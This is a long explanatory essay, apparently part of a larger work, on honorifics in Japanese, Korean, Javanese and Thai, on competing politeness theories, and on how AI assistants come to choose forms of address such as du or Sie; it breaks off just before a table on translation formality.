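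In the table, an employee uses *irasshaimasu* for a manager when speaking to another department and *mairimasu* when speaking to a client. The verb changes because Japanese speakers distinguish *uchi* ("inside"), the group they speak for, from *soto* ("outside"), and they don't raise their own side to an outsider. When the employee speaks to a client, the whole company is *uchi*, so the employee drops *-san* and uses a humble verb for the manager. The Council applies the same rule to families. *Chichi wa raishū kaigai e irasshaimasu* ("My father is going abroad next week") is inappropriate to an outsider because it raises the speaker's father. Polite *ikimasu* is acceptable, and humble *mairimasu* is more courteous.

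The boundary depends on the listener. If the caller is Tanaka's daughter, Tanaka belongs to her side, and the employee goes back to *irasshaimasu*. An assistant drafting a message about Tanaka therefore has to know whether the recipient is a colleague, a client or a relative.

Careful speakers disagree about some cases. Suppose a junior employee tells a department head about a section chief, who ranks between them. Some say the employee shouldn't raise the section chief, because the department head wouldn't see the chief as someone to raise. Others say the employee may, because raising the section chief raises the department head further. The Council finds both views reasonable and leaves the choice to the situation and the distance between the three people. It gives firmer guidance about a respected person whom the listener has never met. Telling a friend that an old schoolmate from the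 year above *irasshatta* ("came", respectful) can make the friend feel pushed into honouring a stranger.

Usage also varies by region. In the Kansai area around Osaka and Kyoto, speakers commonly use the respectful ending *-haru* even when talking about their own family, as in *Uchi no tōsan, ie ni ite-harimasu* ("My dad's at home").

An honorific sentence often doesn't name the person it honours. Sekizawa and Yanaka (2023), in *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion*, give the example of a boss who asks a junior whether any snacks are left. The junior answers *Nokori wa itadakimashita* ("had the rest", humble). The respect goes to whoever brought the snacks, which could be the boss or another senior person. The answer also leaves out who ate them, which could be the junior alone or the whole team.

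Direct quotation changes whose respect the verb expresses. In one of Sekizawa and Yanaka's examples, the speaker reports Takahashi's announcement that Kimura is going home. The speaker respects Kimura, and both of them respect Takahashi. In a direct quotation, "go home" should be plain *kaeru*, because the words are Takahashi's and Takahashi doesn't honour Kimura. Without the quotation marks it becomes *o-kaeri ni naru*, because the speaker is reporting the fact from their own standpoint. An assistant that summarises an email thread has to make this adjustment for everyone mentioned in it.

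Everyday service talk uses only a small part of this grammar. Hatori's (羽鳥, 2026) study of honorifics in customer service, *接客場面における敬語の使用*, found that they were concentrated in a few set phrases and that complex honorifics were rare. A support chatbot could probably handle most conversations with the same few phrases, though the Council cautions that saying the same phrases to every customer can cause displeasure.

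### Korean: respect that travels with the person

Korean speakers traditionally use respectful forms for a senior person, whoever is listening. An employee telling a client that the company president is coming tomorrow can say *Sajangnim-kkeseo naeil osimnida*, with a respectful title, subject particle and verb. A literal Japanese translation would sound as if the employee didn't know the rule against using respectful forms for members of one's own group when speaking to outsiders.

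Korean doesn't always mark respect for a superior. Under an old rule, speakers leave out the respectful marking for their father when talking to their grandfather, because the father is junior to the listener. *Abeoji-ga wasseumnida* ("Father has come") is polite to the grandfather but doesn't mark respect for the father. The rule has weakened, and in offices people now commonly honour a manager even when speaking to someone more senior. Newspapers leave the marking out even for presidents.

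The Korean verb marker *-si-*, which becomes *-sy-* before some vowels, honours the subject. The speaker chooses the ending after it to suit the listener. These four versions of "Grandmother came yesterday" differ only in the verb.

| Sentence | Respect for Grandmother | Politeness to the listener | A typical speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halmeoni-ga eoje wasseo | unmarked | intimate | a small child to a brother |
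| Halmeoni-ga eoje wasseoyo | unmarked | polite | a small child to a teacher |
| Halmeoni-ga eoje osyeosseo | marked with -sy- | intimate | an adult to a sister |
| Halmeoni-ga eoje osyeosseoyo | marked with -sy- | polite | an adult to a neighbour |

The adult's casual speech to a sister doesn't reduce the respect shown to Grandmother, and the child's *-yo* doesn't add any. A system that sorts Korean sentences into "formal" and "informal" can't properly classify the two middle rows.

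*Honorification in Korean as Expressive Meaning* (2006) lists the other places where a speaker can mark respect: a suffix on a noun, a special noun, a special particle or a different verb. *Halmeoni-ga bap-eul meogeosseoyo* ("Grandmother ate a meal") is polite to the listener but barely marks respect for Grandmother. The respectful version, *Halmeoni-kkeseo jinji-reul deusyeosseoyo*, replaces the particle *-ga* with *-kkeseo*, *bap* ("meal") with *jinji*, and the verb for "eat" with a different one that contains *-sy-*. Korean also has a few verbs that honour the person an action is directed at, such as *deurida*, which replaces *juda* ("give") when the recipient is a senior. But it has no everyday pattern like the Japanese *o-… suru* that speakers can apply to many verbs.

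The Korean suffix *-nim* follows a job title or role, as in *sajangnim* ("president") and *seonsaengnim* ("teacher"). *-Ssi* follows a full name or given name, as in *Minsu-ssi*, and translators can mistake it for an equivalent of Japanese *-san*. An employee who called the boss by name with *-ssi* would sound presumptuous, and *-ssi* after a bare surname can sound condescending. Banks, hospitals and websites often use a full name with *-nim*, so this is a sensible choice for an assistant that knows only the user's name.

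### The Korean speech levels

A speech level is a set of sentence endings that marks how the speaker treats the listener across the whole utterance. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Building Korean Linguistic Resource for NLU Data Generation*, count six. They needed the full range because they were generating training sentences for a banking app's customer service system, and customers phrase requests at different levels. The four levels in common use are shown here with the request "Open an account for me".

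| Level | Request | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| hapsyo | Gyejwa gaeseol haejusipsio | announcements, formal meetings, speaking to customers |
| haeyo | Gyejwa gaeseol haejwoyo | most polite conversation |
| hae | Gyejwa gaeseol haejwo | close friends, siblings, children |
| haera | Gyejwa gaeseol haejwora | close friends and juniors |

The names come from each level's command form of the verb "do". The other two levels, *hao* and *hage*, are in decline. Speakers once used *hao* much as they now use *haeyo*, but many came to associate it with overbearing officials, and it survives mainly on signs, in historical dramas and in some dialects. *Hage* is for a junior whom the speaker treats with some consideration, such as an elderly professor's student or a son-in-law. Some descriptions add a seventh level, *hasoseo*, for addressing kings and God. An assistant has little reason to use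 any of the three, though it should recognise them in a novel or a prayer.

Yoon and colleagues classify *haeyo* as informal speech between people with some degree of intimacy. That description is too narrow, as strangers also use it all the time. But *haeyo* alone may not be polite enough. The *haejwoyo* in the table has no *-si-*, and a bank clerk might find it a little curt. A customer would more usually say *haejuseyo*, which is at the same speech level but adds *-si-* to show respect for the person being asked the favour.

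Korean books and newspapers also use the *haera* statement ending *-da*, because they address no one in particular, and readers don't take offence. Japanese newspapers use plain endings for the same reason. So an assistant can write a summary in plain endings without being rude, then go back to polite ones to ask the user whether it is short enough.

Age influences these choices more visibly in Korean than in Japanese. *Analysis of politeness strategies in Japanese and Korean conversations between males* compared conversations in the two languages, but only between men who had just met. The Korean speakers' levels clearly followed the age difference, but the Japanese speakers' levels didn't, partly because they used utterances with no politeness marking. One way to do this is to break off before the verb, whose ending would mark politeness. A speaker can ask whether the listener has sent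 a file by saying only *Fairu wa, mō…?* ("The file, already…?"). Age still showed in how the Japanese speakers shifted between levels over time. Unfinished sentences are of little use to an assistant, because a written answer full of them would be tiresome.

### Javanese: a different word for "sugar"

Javanese, which over 98 million people speak, mainly on the Indonesian island of Java, marks respect chiefly through vocabulary. A Javanese speaker may have to change most of the words in a sentence, while a Korean speaker changes the end of the verb. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) describes four modern speech levels, simplified from a more elaborate traditional system. Its example is about a woman, Mbak Srini, eating *pecel* (vegetables in peanut sauce) from a *pincuk* (a folded banana leaf).

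| Level | Sentence | Basic vocabulary | Honorific words for Srini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ngoko | Mbak Srini mangan pecel ajange pincuk | ngoko | no |
| ngoko alus | Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambenge pincuk | ngoko | yes |
| krama | Mbak Srini nedha pecel ajangipun pincuk | krama | no |
| krama alus | Mbak Srini dhahar pecel ambengipun pincuk | krama | yes |

*Ngoko* is the everyday Javanese vocabulary for equals and juniors, and *krama* is the formal vocabulary for superiors and people the speaker doesn't know well. *Alus* means "refined". Each sentence translates word for word as "Mbak Srini eat pecel, its plate a pincuk", but "eat" is *mangan* in ngoko and *nedha* in krama, and the ending for "its" changes from *-e* to *-ipun*.

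Farhansyah and colleagues rank the levels on a single scale, each suited to a listener of higher status than the last. Their sentences suggest something closer to the Korean table, with one choice for the listener and another for the person being discussed. The speaker chooses the basic vocabulary, and *-e* or *-ipun* with it, to suit the listener. Both *alus* versions use *dhahar*, the honorific word for "eat", to honour Srini, who is eating. If Srini is also the listener, the two choices tend to become more respectful together, and a single scale works well enough. It works less well when a speaker chats to an old friend about a respected teacher, because the natural combination is ngoko with honorific words for the teacher.

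In a second example, a woman called Bu Haiti is going to buy 25 kilos of sugar. Between ngoko and krama, "going to" changes from *arep* to *badhe*, "buy" from *tuku* to *tumbas*, "sugar" from *gula* to *gendhis* and even "twenty-five" from *selawe* to *selangkung*. In the *alus* versions, "buy" is *mundhut*, which honours Bu Haiti, and the speaker uses *adalem*, a humble word for "I". *Kilo* is one of many words with only one form, so it doesn't change.

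Two Javanese speakers in a conversation may use different levels. Farhansyah and colleagues expect a student to speak krama alus to a teacher, who may answer in ngoko. Brown and Gilman described the same one-sided pattern for older European pronouns, but in Javanese it extends to everyday words, including the names of groceries. Indonesian, the national language, has more and less polite ways to address people but no comparable levels, so Javanese speakers who are unsure which level to use can switch to it. An assistant could do the same, though a user who wrote in Javanese presumably wanted an answer in Javanese.

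### What an honorific adds to the meaning

The first six Tanaka sentences are all true if Tanaka comes tomorrow and false otherwise. Their honorifics express the speaker's relationship to Tanaka or the listener, which doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. Someone who checks a translation only for factual accuracy would accept all six.

Negating a sentence doesn't negate the respect its honorifics express. *Tanaka-san wa irasshaimasen* ("Tanaka isn't coming") denies that Tanaka is coming but still expresses respect for Tanaka. A speaker can't use it to mean "Tanaka is coming, but I don't respect Tanaka". Likewise, the question *irasshaimasu ka* asks only about the visit. In English, someone who says "The damn bus isn't here" is still annoyed with the bus. McCready, in *A Semantics for Honorifics with Reference to Thai* (2014), reports that most recent work in formal semantics therefore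 treats honorific meaning as expressive, the linguist Christopher Potts's term for meaning that is separate from what a sentence asserts. Another reason is that honorifics are hard to paraphrase. "I respect Tanaka" doesn't capture what *irassharu* conveys, because it turns the respect into a claim that a listener can dispute.

The meaning of leaving out an honorific is less clear. According to *Honorification in Korean as Expressive Meaning*, a verb without *-si-* lacks the extra meaning but is not marked for "no respect". The Council warns that leaving out an honorific expresses a different relationship from using one. Both views can be right if listeners infer the different relationship from the absence of an honorific they expected. No one notices a missing *-si-* in a sentence about a cat, but when the sentence is about the listener's grandmother, the listener expects *-si-* and looks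 for a reason why it is missing.

Semanticists disagree about what honorifics express. Potts and Kawahara proposed in 2004 that they express an emotional attitude, represented as a range on a scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). A Japanese respectful verb places the speaker's attitude towards the subject in the range [0.8, 1]. McCready objects that this makes an honorific nearly the same as an admiring "damn", and that people also use honorifics without feeling anything, or about people they dislike. In a later version by Potts, each new expression can narrow the existing range. McCready doubts that too, because attitudes can change during a conversation as well as become more precise.

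The objection about feeling is strong. The Council itself lists several motives for using a respectful form, including sincere respect and the wish to keep someone at a distance. People may also use one only because the situation requires it, a practice linguists call discernment. The emotional account is also awkward for an assistant, since it would make every *irassharu* a report of warm feelings that the assistant may not have.

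McCready's alternative is that honorifics indicate how formal the situation is. A situation has three measures, each a range between 0 and 1: psychological distance (how close the people feel), social distance (how far apart their roles are) and formality (how formal the occasion and topic are). Averaging the three lower limits and the three upper limits gives the overall register, *R*. Take a first meeting with a client, with psychological distance [0.5, 0.7], social distance [0.7, 0.9] and formality [0.6, 0.8]. Then

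*R* = [(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3, (0.7 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3] = [0.6, 0.8].

Words have ranges too. Low forms lie within 0 to 0.4, middle forms within 0.3 to 0.7 and high forms from 0.6 up to 1. A sentence's level is the average of its honorifics, provided their ranges overlap, and the sentence is appropriate if its level overlaps with *R*. In Thai, a man might combine the middle-level pronoun *raw* ("I") with the high politeness particle *khráp*. If each word covers its whole band, the average is [0.45, 0.85], which overlaps with [0.6, 0.8], so the sentence suits the meeting. The low pronoun *kuu* with *khráp* is ruled out, because 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1 have nothing in common. (Women say *khá* where men say *khráp*, so a Thai-speaking assistant that uses the particle also has to pick a gender.)

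McCready's account in *The semantics and pragmatics of honorification* (2019) handles politeness toward the listener well, including the fine shades that speakers convey by mixing levels. It handles respect for a third person less well. The adult's remark to a sister, *Halmeoni-ga eoje osyeosseo*, combines a respectful verb with an intimate ending. If the verb counted as high and the ending as low, McCready's rule against combining distant levels would exclude an ordinary Korean sentence. McCready acknowledges a related difficulty, which is that Japanese speakers often combine distant levels. The book does distinguish honorifics that belong to the whole utterance from those that belong to a person in it, and it allows honorifics to affect the register either directly or indirectly. The emotional account avoids this problem because it ties each attitude to a particular person. A better theory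 probably needs McCready's idea of formality for the ending and something tied to the individual for *-si-*.

A speaker who knows what the honorifics mean still has to choose when two demands of politeness conflict. Davis (2020) explains such choices by ranking competing constraints, so that a speaker satisfies the more important one and breaks the other. The Japanese in-group rule fits this account because, when talking to a client, not raising one's own side matters more than honouring one's boss. Davis also examines subjects that include the speaker or the listener, which are hard because one verb has to apply to everyone. In "The professor and I are coming tomorrow", *irasshaimasu* would raise the speaker as well as the professor, while *mairimasu* would humble them both. One solution is to give each person a separate verb, as in *Sensei ga irassharu node, watashi mo mairimasu* ("The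 professor is coming, so I'm coming too").

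## What politeness theory says about choosing a form

Japanese speakers have to choose between plain and polite verb endings, and linguists have two main explanations of how people make such choices. One is that speakers are polite to protect each other's self-image, especially when they ask for something, criticise or refuse. The other is that they use the form their social position calls for, whatever they are saying. The debate has mostly been about Japanese, where polite endings appear even on remarks that ask nothing of the listener.

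### Face and threats to it

The first explanation goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied everyday encounters in the 1950s and 1960s. Goffman called the public self-image a person claims in an interaction *face*, which others can support or threaten. *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* (Pizziconi, 2003) quotes his definition, a "positive social value a person effectively claims for himself". A dinner host, for example, claims to be a decent cook. A guest who announces that the rice is burnt damages that claim, while one who quietly eats around the burnt part supports it. Goffman thought people try to maintain both their own face and everyone else's, because nobody can keep up an image that others refuse to recognise.

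Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) built a detailed model on this idea. (Penelope Brown is not the Brown who wrote with Gilman about T and V forms.) They had found striking parallels in how speakers of different languages word polite sentences, and they proposed face as the common motive. They divided face into negative face, the wish to act without interference, and positive face, the wish for approval and appreciation.

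Many ordinary acts go against one of these wants, and Brown and Levinson call them face-threatening acts. A request threatens the listener's negative face because it pressures them to act. Criticism threatens their positive face. An apology threatens the speaker's own face because it admits a fault. In this model, the speaker has five options, shown here with a request to check a report by tomorrow. The numbers in the last column are invented for the example that follows.

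| Strategy | Example | Weight of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Say it baldly | "Check this report by tomorrow." | 3–4 |
| Positive politeness (show liking or common ground) | "You always find the mistakes. Will you read this by tomorrow?" | 5–7 |
| Negative politeness (show reluctance to impose) | "Sorry to disturb you. Could you possibly read this by tomorrow?" | 8–11 |
| Hint | "This is due tomorrow, and I can't see my own mistakes any more." | 12–13 |
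| Say nothing | The speaker checks the report alone. | 14–15 |

A more cautious strategy isn't always better. The listener may miss a hint, and a friend who hears an elaborate apology may wonder what has gone wrong. Bald wording is also normal when speed matters, as in "Look out!"

In Brown and Levinson's model, speakers choose a strategy by judging how serious the threat is. Its weight, *W*, is a sum:

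*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and listener, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is how great an imposition the act is in their culture. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5 and checking the report has an *R* of 3.

With a close friend at work, *D* and *P* are both 1, so *W* = 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, which is in the range for positive politeness. In German the request might be *Du findest doch immer alle Fehler. Liest du das bis morgen mal durch?* ("You always find all the mistakes. Will you read this through by tomorrow?"). With a department head the speaker barely knows, *D* and *P* are both 4, so *W* = 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. That calls for negative politeness, such as *Entschuldigen Sie die Störung. Hätten Sie vielleicht Zeit, das bis morgen durchzulesen?* ("Sorry to disturb you. Would you perhaps have time to read this through by tomorrow?").

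If the speaker only wants to borrow a pen, *R* is 1, and the weight falls to 3 for the friend and 9 for the department head. The friend may get a bald *Gib mir mal einen Stift* ("Give me a pen"), and the head may get a shorter question than before. But the pronouns stay the same, because the choice between *du* and *Sie* doesn't depend on the size of the favour.

Adding up the three numbers also hides a difference that matters for pronouns. A request to a manager who is an old friend (*D* = 1, *P* = 5) has the same weight as the same request to a stranger of equal rank at another company (*D* = 5, *P* = 1), yet a German speaker would probably say *du* to the manager and *Sie* to the stranger. To choose a form of address, a speaker needs to know *D* and *P* separately and hardly needs *R*.

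Brown and Levinson class honorifics as negative politeness. Speakers use them to show deference, recognising the listener's higher standing and signalling that they don't mean to intrude. Familiar pronouns and terms like "brother" count as positive politeness, since they treat the listener as one of the speaker's own group. Honorifics play a fairly small part in the model, which is mainly about other wording, such as hedges and indirect questions. Even so, Kibort's *Respect*, an entry in an inventory of grammatical features, calls the model the most widely accepted explanation of politeness in language, including grammatical respect.

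### The objection from Japanese

Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, tested the model on a simple statement of fact. A Japanese speaker can say "Today is Saturday" as *Kyō wa doyōbi da* to a sister, *Kyō wa doyōbi desu* to a colleague or *Kyō wa doyōbi de gozaimasu* to a hotel guest. All three sentences mean the same thing and none threatens the listener's face, but the speaker still has to choose between them, and the wrong choice would be rude or ridiculous. If honorifics exist to soften threats to face, Brown and Levinson have to find a threat in every Japanese sentence, even a neutral statement like this one.

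Matsumoto concluded that honorifics acknowledge a relationship. Drawing on social scientists such as Chie Nakane and Takeo Doi, she argued that Japanese people see themselves mainly as members of groups and networks, and that they want to get on smoothly with others and respond as their position requires. She wrote that the wish to protect a private territory, which Brown and Levinson call negative face, "seems alien to Japanese" (quoted in Pizziconi).

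Matsumoto's other main example was *Dōzo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which people say when they introduce themselves. It is used like "Pleased to meet you", but literally means something closer to "Please treat me favourably". She read it as a request, and so an imposition. In Brown and Levinson's model, speakers show deference by keeping impositions small, so a greeting should not be able to show deference by imposing.

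Sachiko Ide's *Formal Forms and Discernment* (1989) treats the choice of pronouns, terms of address, speech levels and set phrases as a matter of discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), in which speakers use the form the situation requires. Ide contrasted this with volition, in which speakers decide for themselves how to make a message welcome, for example by joking, seeking agreement or asking a question instead of giving an order.

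In a 1986 study of Japanese and American English, Ide, Hill and their colleagues found that discernment was more prominent in Japanese and volition in American English. They saw this as a difference of degree, because they thought discernment was fundamental to politeness everywhere. Discernment sets the minimum a speaker must do to avoid giving offence, and volition covers what the speaker may add. Americans have such minimums too, such as not addressing a judge as "buddy".

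In *Politeness phenomena in modern Chinese* (1990), Yueguo Gu raised a related objection based on Chinese, whose verbs don't mark respect. Gu argued that Chinese speakers don't normally regard an offer or invitation as a threat to the other person's freedom. By Brown and Levinson's definition, a host who presses a guest to stay for dinner after two refusals is imposing, but many Chinese guests would see the insistence as a sign that the invitation is sincere.

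Gu also held that society expects politeness of its members, so it is more than a tool for getting along. He set out these expectations as maxims. In the handbook entry *Politeness*, Kasper traces this approach to the philosopher H. P. Grice, who noted that his maxims for exchanging information might need a politeness maxim beside them. One of Gu's maxims is to lower oneself and raise the other person, as when a speaker asks for a stranger's "honourable surname" (*guìxìng*). Another is to use the right term of address, which for Gu recognises the listener's place in society. This is close to Ide's discernment, though Gu derived it from Chinese courtesies rather than verb endings.

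### Replies in defence of face

Brown and Levinson conceded in the introduction they added in 1987 that honorifics and forms of address can accompany a threat of any size, and can go with positive politeness as well as negative. This fits the German example, in which the pronoun didn't depend on the size of the favour. But Pizziconi objects that they still tied honorifics to threats of some kind.

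Two defences from 1997, by Usami and by Fukada and Asato, argued from the formula itself that the listener's power counts towards *W* whatever the speaker is saying. If "Today is Saturday" imposes nothing, *R* can be 0, and with the earlier numbers *W* is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 for the friend and 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 for the department head, so the head gets the more polite sentence. Pizziconi replies that this doesn't explain why a remark about the day should be a threat at all, or what the honorific is softening. The arithmetic gives the right form, but only from *D* and *P*, which are much the same facts about social position that Matsumoto and Ide had pointed to.

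Pizziconi's argument against Matsumoto's second example is stronger. *Dōzo* normally introduces an offer or invitation, while *sumimasen* ("excuse me") introduces a request. *Sumimasen ga, mado o akete kudasai* is a request to open the window for the speaker's sake, whereas *Dōzo, mado o akete kudasai* means "feel free to open the window."

The humble frame in *onegai shimasu* supports the same conclusion, because speakers use it for actions that benefit the person they honour. A student can offer to write down the class's email addresses for a teacher with *O-kaki shimashō ka?* ("Shall I write them?"), but the same words sound odd when they refer to the student's own essay. The teacher outranks the student in both cases, so rank alone doesn't determine whether the humble form is right. Pizziconi concludes that the greeting flatters the listener as someone with the power to grant favours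 and isn't a real imposition. This makes it a clear case of positive politeness between people who aren't close.

Japanese speakers do pay attention to private territory, so the claim that it is alien to Japanese is also overstated. They often soften a judgement about the listener by turning it into a question. Pizziconi cites the linguist Akio Kamio's example *Kimi wa hashagisugi da* ("You're too excited"), which becomes *Kimi, hashagisugi ja nai no* ("Aren't you a bit too excited?"). Neither version contains an honorific. Another study she cites found that Japanese speakers are careful about asking after a listener's abilities or expressing certain wishes and feelings, because doing so may intrude. A question about a professor's desires, such as *Sensei, kōhii ga nomitai desu ka?* ("Do you want to drink coffee?"), can therefore sound wrong to the professor despite its polite ending.

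Ide's dividing line between required forms and chosen strategies is also less firm than it looks. The 1986 study collected 20 Japanese ways of asking to borrow a pen. "Lend me one" suits a speaker who knows the listener has a pen, and *Aru?* ("Got one?") suits a speaker who doesn't. Speakers therefore have to fit strategies to the situation, as they do required forms. A manager who begs an assistant to do a routine job may sound sarcastic, just as a friend who suddenly uses honorifics may sound offended.

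Pizziconi holds that people everywhere attend to both kinds of face and use similar linguistic means to do it, but that cultures differ in what counts as gaining or losing face and in how openly people must attend to it. This view fits Gu's example of the insistent host, since pressing food on a guest can honour the guest in one place and pester them in another. It is also harder to disprove than Brown and Levinson's version, because a defender can explain almost any custom by saying that different things count as gaining or losing face there.

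### Speakers who change level in mid-conversation

Two people often change the honorific forms they use with each other while their social positions stay the same, so honorifics must reflect more than position. *Analysis of politeness strategies in Japanese and Korean conversations between males* shows how common these changes are even among strangers. Ten men aged 35, five speaking Japanese and five Korean, each talked for about 15 minutes with six people they had never met, one man and one woman at each of the ages 25, 35 and 45. The researcher coded how each of the men's utterances ended and whether it moved to a different speech level.

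| The men's utterances | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Polite ending | 63% | 72% |
| Plain ending | 13% | 15% |
| No ending that marks politeness | 24% | 13% |
| Drops from polite to plain | 204 | 296 |
| Drops that coders judged friendly | 32% | 41% |
| Drops that coders judged rude | 0% | 0% |

In one Korean conversation, a younger man tells an older man that he works for the national horse racing authority. The older man exclaims *Wa, jugineunde!* ("Wow, terrific!") without a polite ending, then immediately returns to one when he asks whether it's a good place to work. Their ages and ranks haven't changed, but dropping the ending makes his admiration sound spontaneous. In a questionnaire afterwards, none of the study's participants reported any rudeness.

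But the coders judged most of the drops neutral. For example, one Japanese speaker hears that getting a seat on the train from Shinjuku is a battle and repeats *Batoru* ("A battle") to himself, which helps the conversation flow but has little to do with face. In both languages, the men dropped to plain endings least often with the 45-year-olds, and friendly drops were also rarest with them. Japanese speakers who dropped a level with an older person tended to return to polite endings at once.

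These results count against the idea that speakers passively submit to a system of rules. They fit the less strict version in the 1986 study quite well, which has a required minimum and allows some freedom above it. But the results come from ten men on their best behaviour, so they can't show how much freedom people have with a boss of many years. They also depend on the coders' judgement of which drops were friendly.

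Some shifts in formality are also hard for Brown and Levinson to explain. In an interview that Pizziconi takes from a 1997 study, a woman speaks formally to a man she has known for years, then drops the formality when she criticises him. Criticism is a clear threat to face, so if honorifics soften threats, she should have used more of them. She seems instead to have reminded him of their friendship. Brown and Levinson can describe this as a switch to positive politeness, but their formula wouldn't have predicted it.

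Polite endings can also show that a sentence is meant for the listener. In an example from the linguist Senko Maynard, two police officers are watching a bar. One of them notices movement and says *Hitori dete kita* ("Someone's come out") with a plain ending, almost thinking aloud, then tells his colleague *Ano ko desu yo* ("That's the girl") with a polite one. Another researcher found that speakers put polite endings on questions and suggestions even in conversations that otherwise use plain endings. Addressing someone directly seems to require paying more attention to them.

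Speakers also vary the forms they use for people they mention. Dunn, who studied speeches at Japanese wedding receptions, cites earlier research in which speakers both used and omitted honorifics for the same person on the same occasion. Some of these shifts followed a change in the speaker's attitude towards that person. An assistant summarising such a conversation can't infer from one missing honorific that the speaker doesn't respect the person.

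### Politeness as a judgement

Brown and Levinson locate politeness in the speaker's strategy, and Ide locates it largely in the rules of the community. Many later researchers locate it in how the participants in a conversation evaluate what somebody has said, which they may disagree about. Linguists call this the discursive approach, and Mills takes it in *English Politeness and Class*. On this view, a dictionary could not settle the Portuguese dispute over *você* in court, and linguists should study the divided reactions to it.

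Richard Watts distinguishes behaviour that people notice from behaviour they expect. He calls behaviour *politic* if it keeps a relationship running normally. The *Sie* that a customer expects at the bank is politic, and the customer will probably not think of it as polite or impolite. Behaviour that falls short of expectations can be rude. Watts calls behaviour that exceeds them polite, and he suspects that speakers do this partly to improve their own standing. This helps to explain over-politeness, the use of a more formal or respectful form than the relationship calls for. The extra respect attracts attention, and the listener looks for a motive, such as coldness, irony or wanting something.

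Okamoto (2011), in *The use and interpretation of addressee honorifics and plain forms in Japanese*, applies a similar idea to verb endings. Speakers use them to build relationships, identities and settings, so the same ending can mean different things and sometimes remains ambiguous. For example, a polite *-masu* between spouses might be a joke or the start of a quarrel.

Part of the dispute may be about the word "politeness". Dimitrova-Galaczi argues in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness* that clearly distinguishing the everyday notion from the theorists' technical one would settle some of it. When Brown and Levinson call an honorific "polite", they mean that it attends to face. A customer who calls a shop assistant polite is giving an opinion, which neither refutes a theory about face nor is refuted by one.

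Discernment best explains which form of address speakers start with, since they need a form before they have anything to soften. Face better explains how they word the rest of the sentence and why they sometimes depart from the form they started with. The discursive approach helps most when people who know the same customs disagree, but it gives the least guidance to someone writing the first sentence.

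### A speaker with no age, rank or group

Brown, Levinson, Matsumoto and Ide wrote about people, so applying their theories to an AI assistant requires inference. Researchers who test language models can avoid this problem by giving the model a human role. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) do this in *We Politely Insist*, which tests models on *taarof*, the Persian custom of ritual offers and refusals. In one scenario, the model is an employee whose boss offers to pour a coffee.

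In Brown and Levinson's model, the user's face matters whether or not the machine has one. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a job application full of mistakes. Pointing them out threatens the user's positive face, say with *R* = 3, and the two have never met, so *D* might be 4. *P* is harder to set, because the user can give orders and end the conversation, which suggests a 5, but cannot punish the assistant as a boss could, which suggests a 1. With the invented ranges above, *W* is 12 if *P* is 5 and 8 if *P* is 1. A weight of 12 would mean only hinting at the mistakes, which is useless to someone who has asked for an opinion. The lower weight leads to more sensible advice here, but it comes from choosing the value of *P* that works, not from any fact about the assistant's position.

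The formula also doesn't determine which pronoun to use, because both *du* and *Sie* can protect face. *Du* suits an assistant that shows liking and *Sie* one that shows restraint, so the developer would have to decide which kind of politeness the product should use.

Discernment is harder to apply, since it starts from the speaker's place in society and an assistant has none. But Ide's definition covers roles as well as ranks, and a machine can fill a role. An assistant on a Japanese bank's website could follow the custom for bank clerks, using polite endings, and respectful verbs for the customer's actions. It could also treat the bank as its own group and use humble forms when referring to the bank's staff. A general assistant that helps with both taxes and love poems has no single human counterpart, so either it borrows a role for each task or users gradually develop a custom for machines.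 Until such a custom develops, the assistant still has to choose a form, because in Japanese even "Today is Saturday" needs a plain or polite ending.

Pizziconi observes that honorifics vary least when power and distance are very large or very small, and most in between. An assistant probably belongs in between, because it is a stranger that some users talk to every day, and it takes orders but often has more information than the person giving them. If her observation carries over, native speakers will disagree more about how an assistant should address them than about how a police officer or a grandmother should.

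On the discursive approach, users' reactions would decide whether a form was polite. An assistant could begin with one form and change it if the user objected. But most people won't object aloud to a pronoun, and an assistant that only reads text can't see their discomfort. Nor can it assume that what works between people will work for it. When the Korean speaker let slip *Wa, jugineunde!*, his listener could hear him laugh. On a screen, between two polite sentences, the same words might strike one user as warm and another as a mistake in the verb endings.

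## Where a model's form of address comes from and how it can be set

An AI assistant has no age or rank, but in German it still addresses users as *du* or *Sie*. Its choice can depend on the text the model first learned from, later training on answers that people preferred, the developer's standing instruction and the user's message. Researchers have measured the effect of instructions fairly precisely. The effect of training is harder to establish because a proper test needs two models that differ only in what they learned from, and large models are expensive to train.

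### The register of the training text

A model that learns by predicting text also learns the forms of address in that text. For example, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, trained an English-to-German system on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. They counted 1.09 million German sentences with familiar address and 0.48 million with formal address, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. When they gave the system 2,000 new English sentences containing "you", with no indication of formality, it used familiar address in 1,471 and formal address in 351, a ratio of 4.2 to 1. In human translations of the same sentences, the ratio was 2 to 1.

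The system had learned which form was more common and then overused it, probably because a translation program normally outputs the version it rates most likely. If *du* is right for "Are you kidding?" 70% of the time, the program will write *du* every time.

Ersoy and colleagues tested two larger models, XGLM and BLOOM, which had only the first stage of training. They gave each model openings of up to three words, such as Spanish *Por la* ("For the"), and had a fluent speaker judge whether the continuation was formal. In Spanish, formal continuations outnumbered informal ones by 45 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and its size. In Arabic the gap was 83 to 100 points. In English it was small, and informal continuations were sometimes more common.

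They suggest that the training text caused this. Many of the Spanish continuations read like news or Wikipedia, and BLOOM's Arabic training text came largely from a collection in Modern Standard Arabic, which they count as formal. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining a model on different text. They also judged the style of whole passages, and a formal news report may not address anyone.

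A model's default also depends on the kind of text it is writing. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had Google's Gemma 3 27B translate English sentences without telling it how formal to be. The table shows how often the translations were formal, counting only those with a recognisable formal or informal marker.

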